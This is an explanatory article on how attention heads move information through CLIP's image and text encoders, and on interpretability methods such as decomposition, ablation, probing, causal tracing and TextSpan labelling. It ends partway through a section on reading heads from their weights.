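# Attention heads and information flow in CLIP's image and text encoders

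## What happens inside CLIP between an input and its embedding?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the caption belongs to the picture and farther apart when it does not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it from scratch on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Engineers have since used its image encoder in language models that accept pictures, and its text encoder in image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

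The final vector is the embedding. CLIP compares two embeddings by scaling both to length one and taking their dot product. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### Training by matching

Training works on batches of pairs. Suppose a batch holds only two, a photo of a dog and a photo of a red bus, each with its caption. The encoders produce four similarities (the values here are invented, but of a realistic size):

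| | "a photo of a dog" | "a red bus on a street" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | **0.31** | 0.14 |
| Bus photo | 0.12 | **0.29** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. For each row, the loss multiplies the similarities by a factor γ and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, then penalises the model if the true caption's probability is low. It does the same down each column, where a caption has to find its picture. For N pairs with image embeddings v and text embeddings t, all of length one:

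$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

The model learns γ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 1/0.07, about 14, and capped it at 100. At 14, the right caption in the dog photo's row has a probability of 0.92. At 100, the same gap of 0.17 makes the right caption about 24 million times likelier than the wrong one, so small differences in cosine similarity matter a lot in CLIP.

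CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture had to be matched to its caption among 32,767 wrong ones. The loss rewards an embedding only for holding enough information to identify its partner in the batch, not for describing the picture completely. OpenAI's team had first trained a model to predict each caption's words. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the words but ignored their order. Replacing prediction with matching made the simpler model another four times more efficient.

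A trained CLIP can classify images without further training or labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate class into a template such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the resulting sentences, and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The wording affects the results. Xia and Liu (2026) point out in their course slides, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, that "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and cite an average gain of almost five points across 36 datasets from using better templates and averaging several of them.

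### From patches to the image embedding

OpenAI trained two kinds of image encoder for CLIP, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Research on attention heads focuses on the transformers, which have them in every layer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the transformers' computation in a form that later work has adopted.

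1. The encoder cuts the picture into equal squares. At 224 by 224 pixels with squares 16 pixels wide, that makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
2. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the square's position. The results are the patch tokens.
3. One more token joins them, the class token. Its starting value is the same for every picture, so at this stage it holds nothing about the image.
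4. All the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens read from one another, and an MLP step (a small two-layer network), which works on each token separately.
5. After the last layer the encoder takes the class token alone and multiplies it by a projection matrix. The product is the image embedding.

Model names encode some of this. ViT-L/14, the "large" transformer with 14-pixel patches, has 24 layers of 16 heads each, 384 heads in all.

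Neither the attention step nor the MLP step overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum for each token is its residual stream. With Z for the matrix of all tokens and l for the layer,

$$\hat Z^{l} = \mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}) + \hat Z^{l}.$$

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Over all layers, the final class token equals its starting value plus one term from each attention step and one from each MLP step. Because the projection is linear, the image embedding is the sum of the projected terms, so one can ask how much each term contributed.

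The class token starts with no information about the image, and the MLPs process each token separately. Any image information the class token ends up with must therefore have come through attention heads.

### The two jobs of an attention head

For each token it updates, an attention head separately determines how much to read from each available token and what to copy from the tokens it reads.

The first job uses queries and keys. One learned matrix turns the reading token into a query q, another turns every token i into a key k, and the match between them fixes the attention weights α, which are never negative and add up to one. The second job uses a single matrix, the value-output matrix W, which the head applies to the state z of each token before adding up the results:

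$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{head output} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_{VO}\, z_i$$

Here d is the length of the query. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention weights to a router. In the paper's example, the weights send information from a patch showing an apple to the class token, while the value-output matrix determines that the information sent is redness. The weights change with each image, whereas the matrix is fixed after training. In the ViT-L/14 model the paper analyses, this matrix has rank 64, so a head can carry at most 64 independent directions of a token 1,024 numbers long.

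An attention map, the usual heat-map picture of a head, shows only the α values. If two heads have identical maps, one could still copy a patch's colour while the other copies its shape.

### From a caption to the text embedding

The text encoder is also a transformer with a residual stream, attention heads and MLPs. Radford and colleagues' base version has 12 layers with 8 heads each. The encoder lowercases the caption, splits it into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a start token and an end-of-text token. The released models accept at most 77 tokens. The end-of-text token plays the same role as the class token in the image encoder. After the last layer, the encoder normalises this token's state and projects it into the shared space.

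The main difference is the causal mask, which lets each token read only from itself and the tokens before it. In "a red bus on a street", the token "red" can read the start token, "a" and itself, but not "bus", so the encoder can record that the bus is red only at "bus" or a later token. Only the end-of-text token can read the entire caption, and the padding in the unused positions after it cannot affect it. The start token can read only itself, so its state is identical for every caption.

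Matching captions to pictures does not require a causal mask. Radford and colleagues kept it so that they could start from a pre-trained language model or add a word-prediction task, both of which they left for future work. *DiT-Air* (2025), a study of image generators, compared a causal CLIP text encoder with one whose tokens could attend in both directions, and found similar zero-shot classification and retrieval. The bidirectional encoder was better at guiding an image generator. It also averaged all its tokens instead of using only the last one, so the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect.

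*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) tested phrases that pick out one object in a picture and found that, in the last layer, the end-of-text token gave an average of 0.68 of its attention to the start token and most of the rest to the words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller share for the start token, between 0.35 and 0.40, in versions of CLIP fine-tuned for long captions. The start token is an obvious candidate for an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little content. Its state is the same for every caption, so what a head copies from it cannot distinguish one caption from another.

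The reason a sink forms is less clear. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token holds useful information. Lavoie and colleagues, citing work on language models, suggest that a sink may limit how much tokens mix when no mixing is needed. *CLIP Tricks You* treats the sink as a defect that keeps the end-of-text token from gathering the caption's meaning. The attention weights are not enough to choose between the two accounts, because they don't show what the heads copy from the words that do get attention.

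### Two networks that never read each other

| | Image encoder | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 196 patch tokens and a class token (16-pixel patches) | Up to 77, including start and end |
| What a token can read | Every token | Itself and earlier tokens |
| Source of the embedding | Class token | End-of-text token |

In the image encoder, information moves in both directions between the patches and the class token. A patch can attend to the class token in one layer, and the class token can attend to that patch in the next. In the text encoder, words cannot attend to the end-of-text token that follows them, so information only moves forward.

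CLIP's image and text encoders run separately, so no attention head in either one has access to the other's input. Only their final embeddings are compared, using a dot product. Although image and text embeddings share a space, they occupy separate regions of it, a separation known as the modality gap.

Multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, usually have a vision encoder that turns the picture into representations the language model can process alongside words (Yang, Tang and colleagues, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). If a model puts both into one sequence, a researcher can measure how a single head divides its attention between picture and words. This can't be measured in CLIP, because its "text heads" and "visual heads" belong to different networks, with different tokens and masks, and no attention map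 contains both picture and words. Researchers can instead compare what the heads contribute to their encoders' outputs, which end in the same space.

The word "text" is ambiguous here because words can enter CLIP either as pixels in an image, which only the image encoder processes, or as caption tokens, which only the text encoder processes. A typographic attack, which places a misleading word in a picture, uses the image encoder. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) gives an example in which a photograph shows a clock and a sign with the word "town", and the caption also includes "town". The method estimates how strongly pairs of input tokens jointly affect the similarity score. For the patch that shows the T and part of the O, it found a strong interaction with another patch of the same word and with the caption token "town". The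 interaction between the sign and the caption token appears in the final score, although neither encoder attended to the other.

### Which models researchers study, and which people use

Most of the evidence comes from four families of models. OpenAI CLIP is the original, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction whose most studied versions were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image–caption pairs. Gandelsman and colleagues studied three OpenCLIP models, and Gentile and colleagues still used one of them in 2026. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, both from Google, keep the two separate encoders but replace the softmax with a yes-or-no decision about every image–caption combination in the batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) also added captioning and image-only training tasks, and used a dataset of 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages.

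The SigLIP image encoders also differ internally from CLIP's. A single learned query, or probe, attends to all the patch tokens in one attention block at the end, and no class token passes through the layers. *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026) replaced CLIP with SigLIP 2 in an existing system and had to use the probe's output in place of the class token, although both encoders supplied 196 patch tokens.

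Sources differ on how SigLIP's text encoder produces its embedding. Hugging Face's SigLIP code runs without a causal mask and uses the state at the last position, while Tschannen and colleagues describe attention pooling in both encoders of SigLIP 2. According to Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation page, users should pad captions to the full length, 64 tokens by default, and the padding symbol is the same as the end symbol. In that code, the embedding of a six-word caption therefore comes from a position far beyond its last word. Tracing a caption through SigLIP requires knowing which release is in use.

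Two-encoder models remain current in late 2026. *Clipstral* (2026), published by the French company Mistral in November, compares Mistral's model with 13 open-weight encoders. These include SigLIP 2, Meta's Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, Google's TIPSv2, and NVIDIA's C-RADIOv4, which uses SigLIP 2's text encoder. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's original CLIP. It also covers embedders made from multimodal language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which process images and text with one network. These embedders are competitive at retrieval but trail the strongest two-encoder models at image classification.

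Several newer designs have dropped the class token or given it a smaller role. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) reported about 1.5 points better zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from averaging the patch tokens instead of using a class token. *TextRegion* (2025) groups Perception Encoder with SigLIP 2 because both use a learned query in a final pooling block, whereas CLIP carries its class token through the layers. But in *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept a class token among the inputs to that block because they found that it helped small models. Clipstral's image encoder has neither a class token nor a learned query. It takes the largest value of each coordinate across the patch tokens, then applies a linear map. Clipstral's text encoder stays close to CLIP's 2021 design, with a causal mask and an embedding read from the end token.

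These choices limit how far findings about heads carry over between models. In OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP, researchers can examine what any head in any layer writes into the class token. In SigLIP 2, they can do a directly equivalent analysis only in the final pooling block. Clipstral's image encoder has no direct equivalent because none of its tokens gathers information from the whole image.

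## How can the contribution of one attention head be isolated?

Every layer of CLIP's image encoder adds its output to the class token, so researchers can split the final embedding into each layer's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues showed how to do this in 2023, first for layers and then for single heads and single patches. Their method captures everything a head adds directly to the embedding, but it omits any effect a component has by changing the input to later layers. Measuring those indirect effects requires other tools, and each can give wrong answers for different reasons.

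### The embedding as a sum

Let P be the projection matrix, and let the subscript "cls" pick out the class token. For an encoder with L layers, the embedding of an image I is

$$M(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{cls}$$

The first term is the same for every picture. In ViT-L/14 each of the two sums has 24 terms.

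The attention terms split further. An attention step adds up the outputs of its heads, and each head adds up what it copies from the tokens it reads. For token i, layer l and head h, the contribution is therefore

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}, \qquad \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}]_{cls} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}$$

Here α is the attention weight that the class token gives to token i in that head. ViT-L/14 represents an image as 256 patch tokens and a class token, so its 24 layers of 16 heads produce 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these vectors. Summing them over i gives one vector per head, while summing over l and h gives one vector per patch, which can be turned into a heat map of the image.

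Each c is a vector in the same space as the caption embeddings, so we can take its dot product with any of them. These dot products add up just as the vectors do. If t is the embedding of "a photo of a dog", then t · c is the amount that one patch, through one head, raised or lowered the caption's score. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image embedding, but that length is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest. Gandelsman and colleagues' TextSpan algorithm uses the shared space to label heads with short descriptions.

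### What to do about layer normalisation

There is a complication. Many versions of CLIP normalise the final class token before projecting it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because σ is computed from the whole token, it depends on all the heads, so each head's contribution after normalization also depends on the other heads.

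Gandelsman and colleagues run the picture through the model, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants. They absorb the multiplying factor into P and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms, which makes the sum exact again for that picture. The layers also normalise their inputs, but the decomposition concerns their outputs, so the only change is to replace z with LN(z) in the formula for c. Gentile and colleagues, who analyse a head's weights without any pictures, fold the learned parameters into the neighbouring matrices.

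With σ fixed, the result is the head's share of this particular embedding. This differs from how much the embedding would change if the head were removed, because removal would also change σ and rescale every other term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On 1,000 text sequences, the fixed-scale estimate for a head differed from its actual direct effect by 49% on average. In a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero.

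That large error is in the raw scores of a language model. In CLIP, rescaling all the terms by the same factor does not change the order of the captions. Only β, which is not rescaled, can change the order when scores are close. Class rankings should therefore be less affected than the GPT-2 figure suggests.

### An example with two heads

Suppose embeddings had two coordinates and only two heads, A and B, contributed to them. The caption "dog" has the embedding (1, 0) and "beach" has (0, 1). For a picture of a dog on a beach, head A adds (0.6, 0.1) and head B adds (0.1, 0.7).

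| | Score for "dog" | Score for "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **A + B** | 0.7 | **0.8** |
| Head B's mean over many pictures | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **A + mean of B** | **0.7** | 0.3 |

With both heads' outputs intact, "beach" scores highest. Mean ablation replaces B's output with its average over a large set of pictures, (0.1, 0.2). The embedding becomes (0.7, 0.3), and "dog" scores highest.

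The average matters because B adds 0.2 in the direction of "beach" on a typical picture, so only the other 0.5 is a response to this one. Setting B to zero would have removed both parts and left (0.6, 0.1). Either calculation shows that B changed the result, but not whether B responded to sand, water or something else that usually comes with beaches.

### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation to three OpenCLIP models. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, left the attention terms unchanged, and classified the images again without further training.

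| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | With all MLP terms at their mean (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

Removing the image-specific part of every MLP term lowered accuracy by one to three points. Replacing the attention terms in more and more layers, starting from the bottom, hardly affected accuracy until the last four layers, where accuracy dropped steeply. In ViT-L/14, these four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads, and later studies of single heads have mostly focused on these layers.

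The class token can also attend to itself, so a late head's output could include information the token already held. In a separate test, replacing that part of the output with its average lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point in each of the three models. Nearly everything in the final sum that helps with ImageNet therefore comes from the patch tokens, through heads in the last four layers.

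### Direct and indirect effects

The experiment measures only a component's direct effect, which is what the component adds straight to the embedding. When Gandelsman and colleagues replace an MLP's term, they change only its entry in the final sum, after the later layers have already run on the MLP's original output. This leaves intact the indirect effect, which is what the component changes by altering the input of later layers. The results therefore don't show that the MLPs and the first 20 layers do little overall.

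The formula leaves out most of each MLP's output, because its MLP terms cover only the class token and each MLP also processes all the patch tokens. Anything an MLP writes to the patch tokens can reach the embedding only if a later head copies it, and the decomposition then attributes it to that head.

In the dog-on-the-beach example, suppose an MLP in an early layer turned a grainy pattern into a signal for sand and stored it in a patch token, and head B later copied that signal to the class token. The decomposition would attribute the full 0.7 to head B and nothing to the MLP, although B would have had nothing to copy without it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found something similar in CLIP, where MLP neurons with a negligible direct effect have a substantial effect through later attention heads.

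The layer results also depend on the task and on the data used for the averages. A term that barely varies between ImageNet photographs is already near its mean, so replacing it with that mean has little effect, even if the term would vary a lot on scanned documents. A head that doesn't help distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes may be essential for another task.

### Attention weights

An attention map shows only α, one of the factors in c. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading this can be in BERT, a language model. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector each token contributes, which is its weight times its transformed state. By this measure, the separator contributed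 little. The heads tended to transform it into a short vector where they gave it a large weight (rank correlation −0.69), so the two factors largely cancelled out. CLIP's text encoder needs the same check because the start token receives much of the attention.

The vector's length alone doesn't determine its effect on a caption's score. A long vector at right angles to the caption's embedding has no effect on the score, and two heads can write long vectors that cancel each other. The dot product t · c accounts for the vector's direction, and adding up the heads accounts for cancellation.

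*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how language researchers came to distrust attention maps. In some experiments, very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. In others, removing the most-attended tokens often made little difference, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the result. Kadem and Zheng still consider the maps useful for forming hypotheses, which an intervention has to test. Attention can also be a poor guide in CLIP. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) found text-encoder heads that attend selectively to the word "no", but the strength of that attention did not correlate with the model's score on negated captions.

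### Linear probes

A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. The researcher collects one internal vector for each of many pictures, for example the class token after layer 12, along with a label such as the number of objects in the picture, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures measures how well the vector predicts the label. Researchers use a linear classifier because of the concern, cited in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a more complex probe may infer features that the network itself doesn't use.

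High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract the information, but the model itself may not extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Probe results alone can point to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. It compared how well a probe could read the count from a token with how much the model's answer changed when the token's state was swapped for another. In the middle layers, the patch tokens that contained objects influenced the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes read the count from these tokens accurately, but the tokens no longer influenced the answer.

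Probes also need a baseline, because even an untrained network passes on a lot of information about its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained probes to predict the positions of people and animals in pictures from the vectors of DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta. The probes explained 88% of the variance. The same probes on a copy of DINOv3 with random weights still explained 41% for people, though only 17% for animals. Without that comparison, the paper would have credited training with the part of the 88% that probes can recover without it.

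### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output and measures what changes. Unlike attention maps and probes, it can show that the model depends on the component. The result depends heavily on the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since training does not make it neutral. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers have adapted to that vector always being present, and setting the head's output to zero removes it.

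*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that ablating a component can damage a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or put them into a state that never came up in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least, a method they call optimal ablation.

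They then compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of the three replacements carries any information about the input, so the differences in damage come entirely from spoofing. Even mean ablation, the better of the other two methods, overstated the importance of a typical component about threefold.

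Whether ablating a head in CLIP gives later layers unusual inputs depends on where the ablation takes place. Gandelsman and colleagues replace terms in the final sum, after all the layers have run, so no later layer receives an unusual input, but this method measures only direct effects. Ablating a head while the model is running includes the indirect effects, but the later layers then have to process the altered state. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) used this second method with zero ablation, switching off the 96 heads of a text encoder one at a time and recomputing the image–text similarity. A large change could mean that a head carries information about negation, or that removing it disrupted the computation in later layers.

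Comparing a head with other heads can help show whether an effect is specific to it. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (March 2026), Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues used the decomposition to look for heads behind gender bias in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. The model was tested on recognising 42 professions in 25,416 photographs, and it labelled 78% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39% of the male doctors. The researchers chose four heads from the last three layers for their gender signal and mean-ablated them. Their measure of gender bias, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average over ten repeats.

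The effect is small overall but large for some professions. Ablating a single head in the final layer raised the share of female doctors classified correctly from 13% to 26%. However, the thresholds for selecting heads were tuned on the same bias score that the experiment reported. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity, and the comparison with random heads, which involved no such tuning, only partly removes it.

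Ablation also removes everything a head does, including effects worth keeping. With the four heads replaced by their means, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 points for nurses. Removing a head can also improve overall performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a smaller CLIP image encoder one by one and found that removing some of them improved image–text retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall.

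A small ablation effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because it is only weak evidence that the head does nothing. If two heads supply the same information, removing either changes almost nothing but removing both seriously harms performance, so testing heads one at a time makes both look dispensable. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair.

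### Causal tracing

Causal tracing avoids artificial replacement values by taking them from a second run of the model. Researchers developed it for language models, to find where a model retrieves a fact, and Quantmeyer and colleagues adapted it to CLIP's text encoder. Suppose the picture shows giraffes. The encoder processes "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and the researcher saves every internal state from the second run. The first caption then goes through again, but this time the researcher overwrites the state of one token in one layer with the saved state from the same place in the negated run. With S for the similarity between caption and picture, the effect of layer l and position p is

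$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p) = \frac{S_{\text{some}} - S_{\text{overwritten}}}{S_{\text{some}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

Suppose the original caption scores 25, the negated one 22 and the overwritten run 23.5 (invented values). The effect is then 0.5, which means that one state was enough to produce half of the difference between the captions. An effect of 1 would mean that the state produced the whole difference.

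The comparison only works if the captions line up token by token, so Quantmeyer and colleagues inserted "some" into the caption without a negation. It also needs a clear difference between the two scores, because a denominator near zero makes the ratio meaningless. They analysed correctly classified, ambiguous and misclassified examples separately, partly for this reason and partly because tracing a misclassified example can't show how the model classifies others correctly.

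Effects from different layers don't add up to 1, because a state in layer 2 and a state in layer 10 can each produce the full difference if the same information passes through both. A token's state is the sum of everything written to it so far, so tracing whole states shows which layers and tokens matter but not which heads. To test one head, the researcher has to copy only that head's output.

Copying activations from a real run makes unnatural states less likely but does not rule them out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the states that a model reaches on real inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which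 is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore a state the model never reaches on real inputs. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of intervening on language models and found that all three moved internal states away from their natural distribution.

If the difference does not affect the later layers, the conclusion stands. But the unnatural state may activate a pathway that real inputs never use, and this pathway may happen to produce the output the researcher expected. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation, and the researcher cannot detect the error from the output alone.

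## What do individual heads in the image encoder represent?

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan, their algorithm for labelling heads with short descriptions, to the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. Some of these heads respond mainly to one property of a picture, such as its colours or the number of objects in it, while others have no clear role. Later work produced similar labels from the heads' weights alone. Results are mixed on whether a head's label predicts the effect of removing it.

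### How TextSpan labels a head

Any vector has some similarity to any caption, so a head's output on a single picture reveals little. TextSpan uses the variation in the output over many pictures. Let c₁, …, c_K be a head's contributions on K pictures and c_avg their mean. The variance explained by a set T of descriptions is

$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{T}\,(c_k - c_{avg})\right\rVert^2$$

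where Proj keeps only the part of a vector that combinations of the descriptions' embeddings can reproduce. The aim is to find m descriptions that make V as large as possible. Principal component analysis solves this problem exactly when any direction is allowed. No such formula exists when each direction has to be the embedding of a sentence, so TextSpan picks one sentence at a time.

1. Run the K pictures through the encoder and stack the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix C.
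2. Embed every description in the pool with the text encoder, keep only the part that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix R.
3. Compute RCᵀ, which holds the dot product of every description with every output, and pick the description whose dot products vary most across the pictures.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every row of C and every row of R.
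5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m descriptions.

Suppose a head produces four outputs, (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate stands for redness and the second for darkness. The pool holds three descriptions (all values are invented):

| Description | Embedding | Variance, round 1 | Embedding without "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red image" | (1, 0) | **9** | (0, 0) | 0 |
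| "a dark red image" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a dark image" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | **1** |

The first round selects "a red image". "A dark red image" ranked second, but most of its variance was due to redness, which the projection in step 4 removed, so the second round selects "a dark image". Without the projection, the descriptions selected for a head that responds to red would be near-synonyms for red.

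### What the 64 heads respond to

Gandelsman and colleagues number layers and heads from 0, so the last four layers are 20 to 23, and L22H8 is head 8 of layer 22. For some heads, the top five descriptions clearly belong together:

| Head | Apparent role | Examples from its top five |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Colour | "Image with a red color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
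| L22H1 | Shape | "An oval", "A semicircular arch" |
| L21H11 | Geographical location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L22H2 | Kind of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter T" |

TextSpan produces the descriptions, but people choose the role names, which can hide differences. For example, the descriptions for the "counting" head include both quantities of things and written numbers, which are different visual patterns. The letter head is a precursor of the word-reading heads that later studies isolated.

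Some heads share a role. At least four respond to colour (L21H0, L21H9, L22H10 and L22H11), so removing one leaves others in place. Several more respond to geographical location. In deeper layers, more of the heads' lists of descriptions centre on one theme. Roughly two-thirds do in layer 22, including one for seasons and one for animals, but only a few do in layer 20. For example, the top five descriptions for L20H7 mix energetic children, a grumpy expression, ceramic patterns, a photo from Bangkok and "Subdued moments".

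To check the labels, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the pictures on which a head's output was most similar to its top description, and most of the pictures matched. They also split the outputs by patch. On a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the description with the largest coefficient in the geolocation head L22H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and it came from the patches showing the tower. A head's output can also be used to find similar pictures. For one test picture, the nearest neighbours were other black-and-white objects when using the colour head and pictures of two objects when using the counting head. These checks rely on looking at examples and don't measure how often a label fits.

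The paper offers three explanations for the heads with no clear role. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, or the pool may have no description of the property it responds to. Some heads may have a meaningful role only in combination with other heads, which labelling them one at a time cannot reveal.

### Do the labels come from the pool?

A more general objection is that TextSpan returns as many descriptions as the researcher requests, all from the pool, so a head that responded to something outside the pool would still get labels.

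This is a practical concern because of how the pool was built. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general characteristics that could apply to a wide range of images. They then asked for more examples of patterns they noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters, which gave them 3,498 sentences in total. A head can only get a list of five letters if the pool contains many sentences about letters.

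One test of how much the descriptions capture involved replacing each of the 64 heads' contributions with its projection onto 60 descriptions chosen for that head, and setting every other term to its average. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 72.77%. Averaging the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, so some of the loss is unrelated to the descriptions.

Each head's value-output matrix has rank 64, so the head's outputs occupy only about 64 dimensions, and step 2 moves the descriptions into that same space. Almost any 60 distinct directions in that space would preserve most of the output, whatever sentences they came from. The paper therefore overstates the compression when it presents the method as reducing a vector of 768 numbers to 60 directions.

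The ChatGPT pool gave higher accuracy than 3,498 common English words or 3,498 random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote about the ImageNet classes without naming them, did better still with short lists, so the smaller pool evidently lacked some useful directions. The two ChatGPT pools gave similar accuracy with lists of 60.

However, accuracy depends only on the direction, not on the sentence attached to it, so it can't show that a label is right. A better check is to label the same heads using a different method and different words.

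### Reading a head from its weights

Gentile and colleagues did this in 2026 with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which uses a head's weights instead of its outputs. Singular value decomposition rewrites the value-output matrix as a sum of simple operations. For a token z,

$$W_{VO}\,z = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot z)\,v_i$$

Each u is a direction the head reads from a token, the matching v is the direction it writes, and σ is the strength of the connection. The last four layers have 64 heads in total, each with 64 such pairs, so SITH can assign 4,096 labels, whereas TextSpan describes 64 heads.

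To label a writing direction, SITH projects it into the shared space and looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum comes close to it. One concept is often not enough. If the direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool has only "red" and "apple", the nearest single match loses half the meaning. The selection algorithm, called COMP, adds one concept at a time and scores each candidate γ by

$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = r\cdot\gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\gamma\cdot s$$

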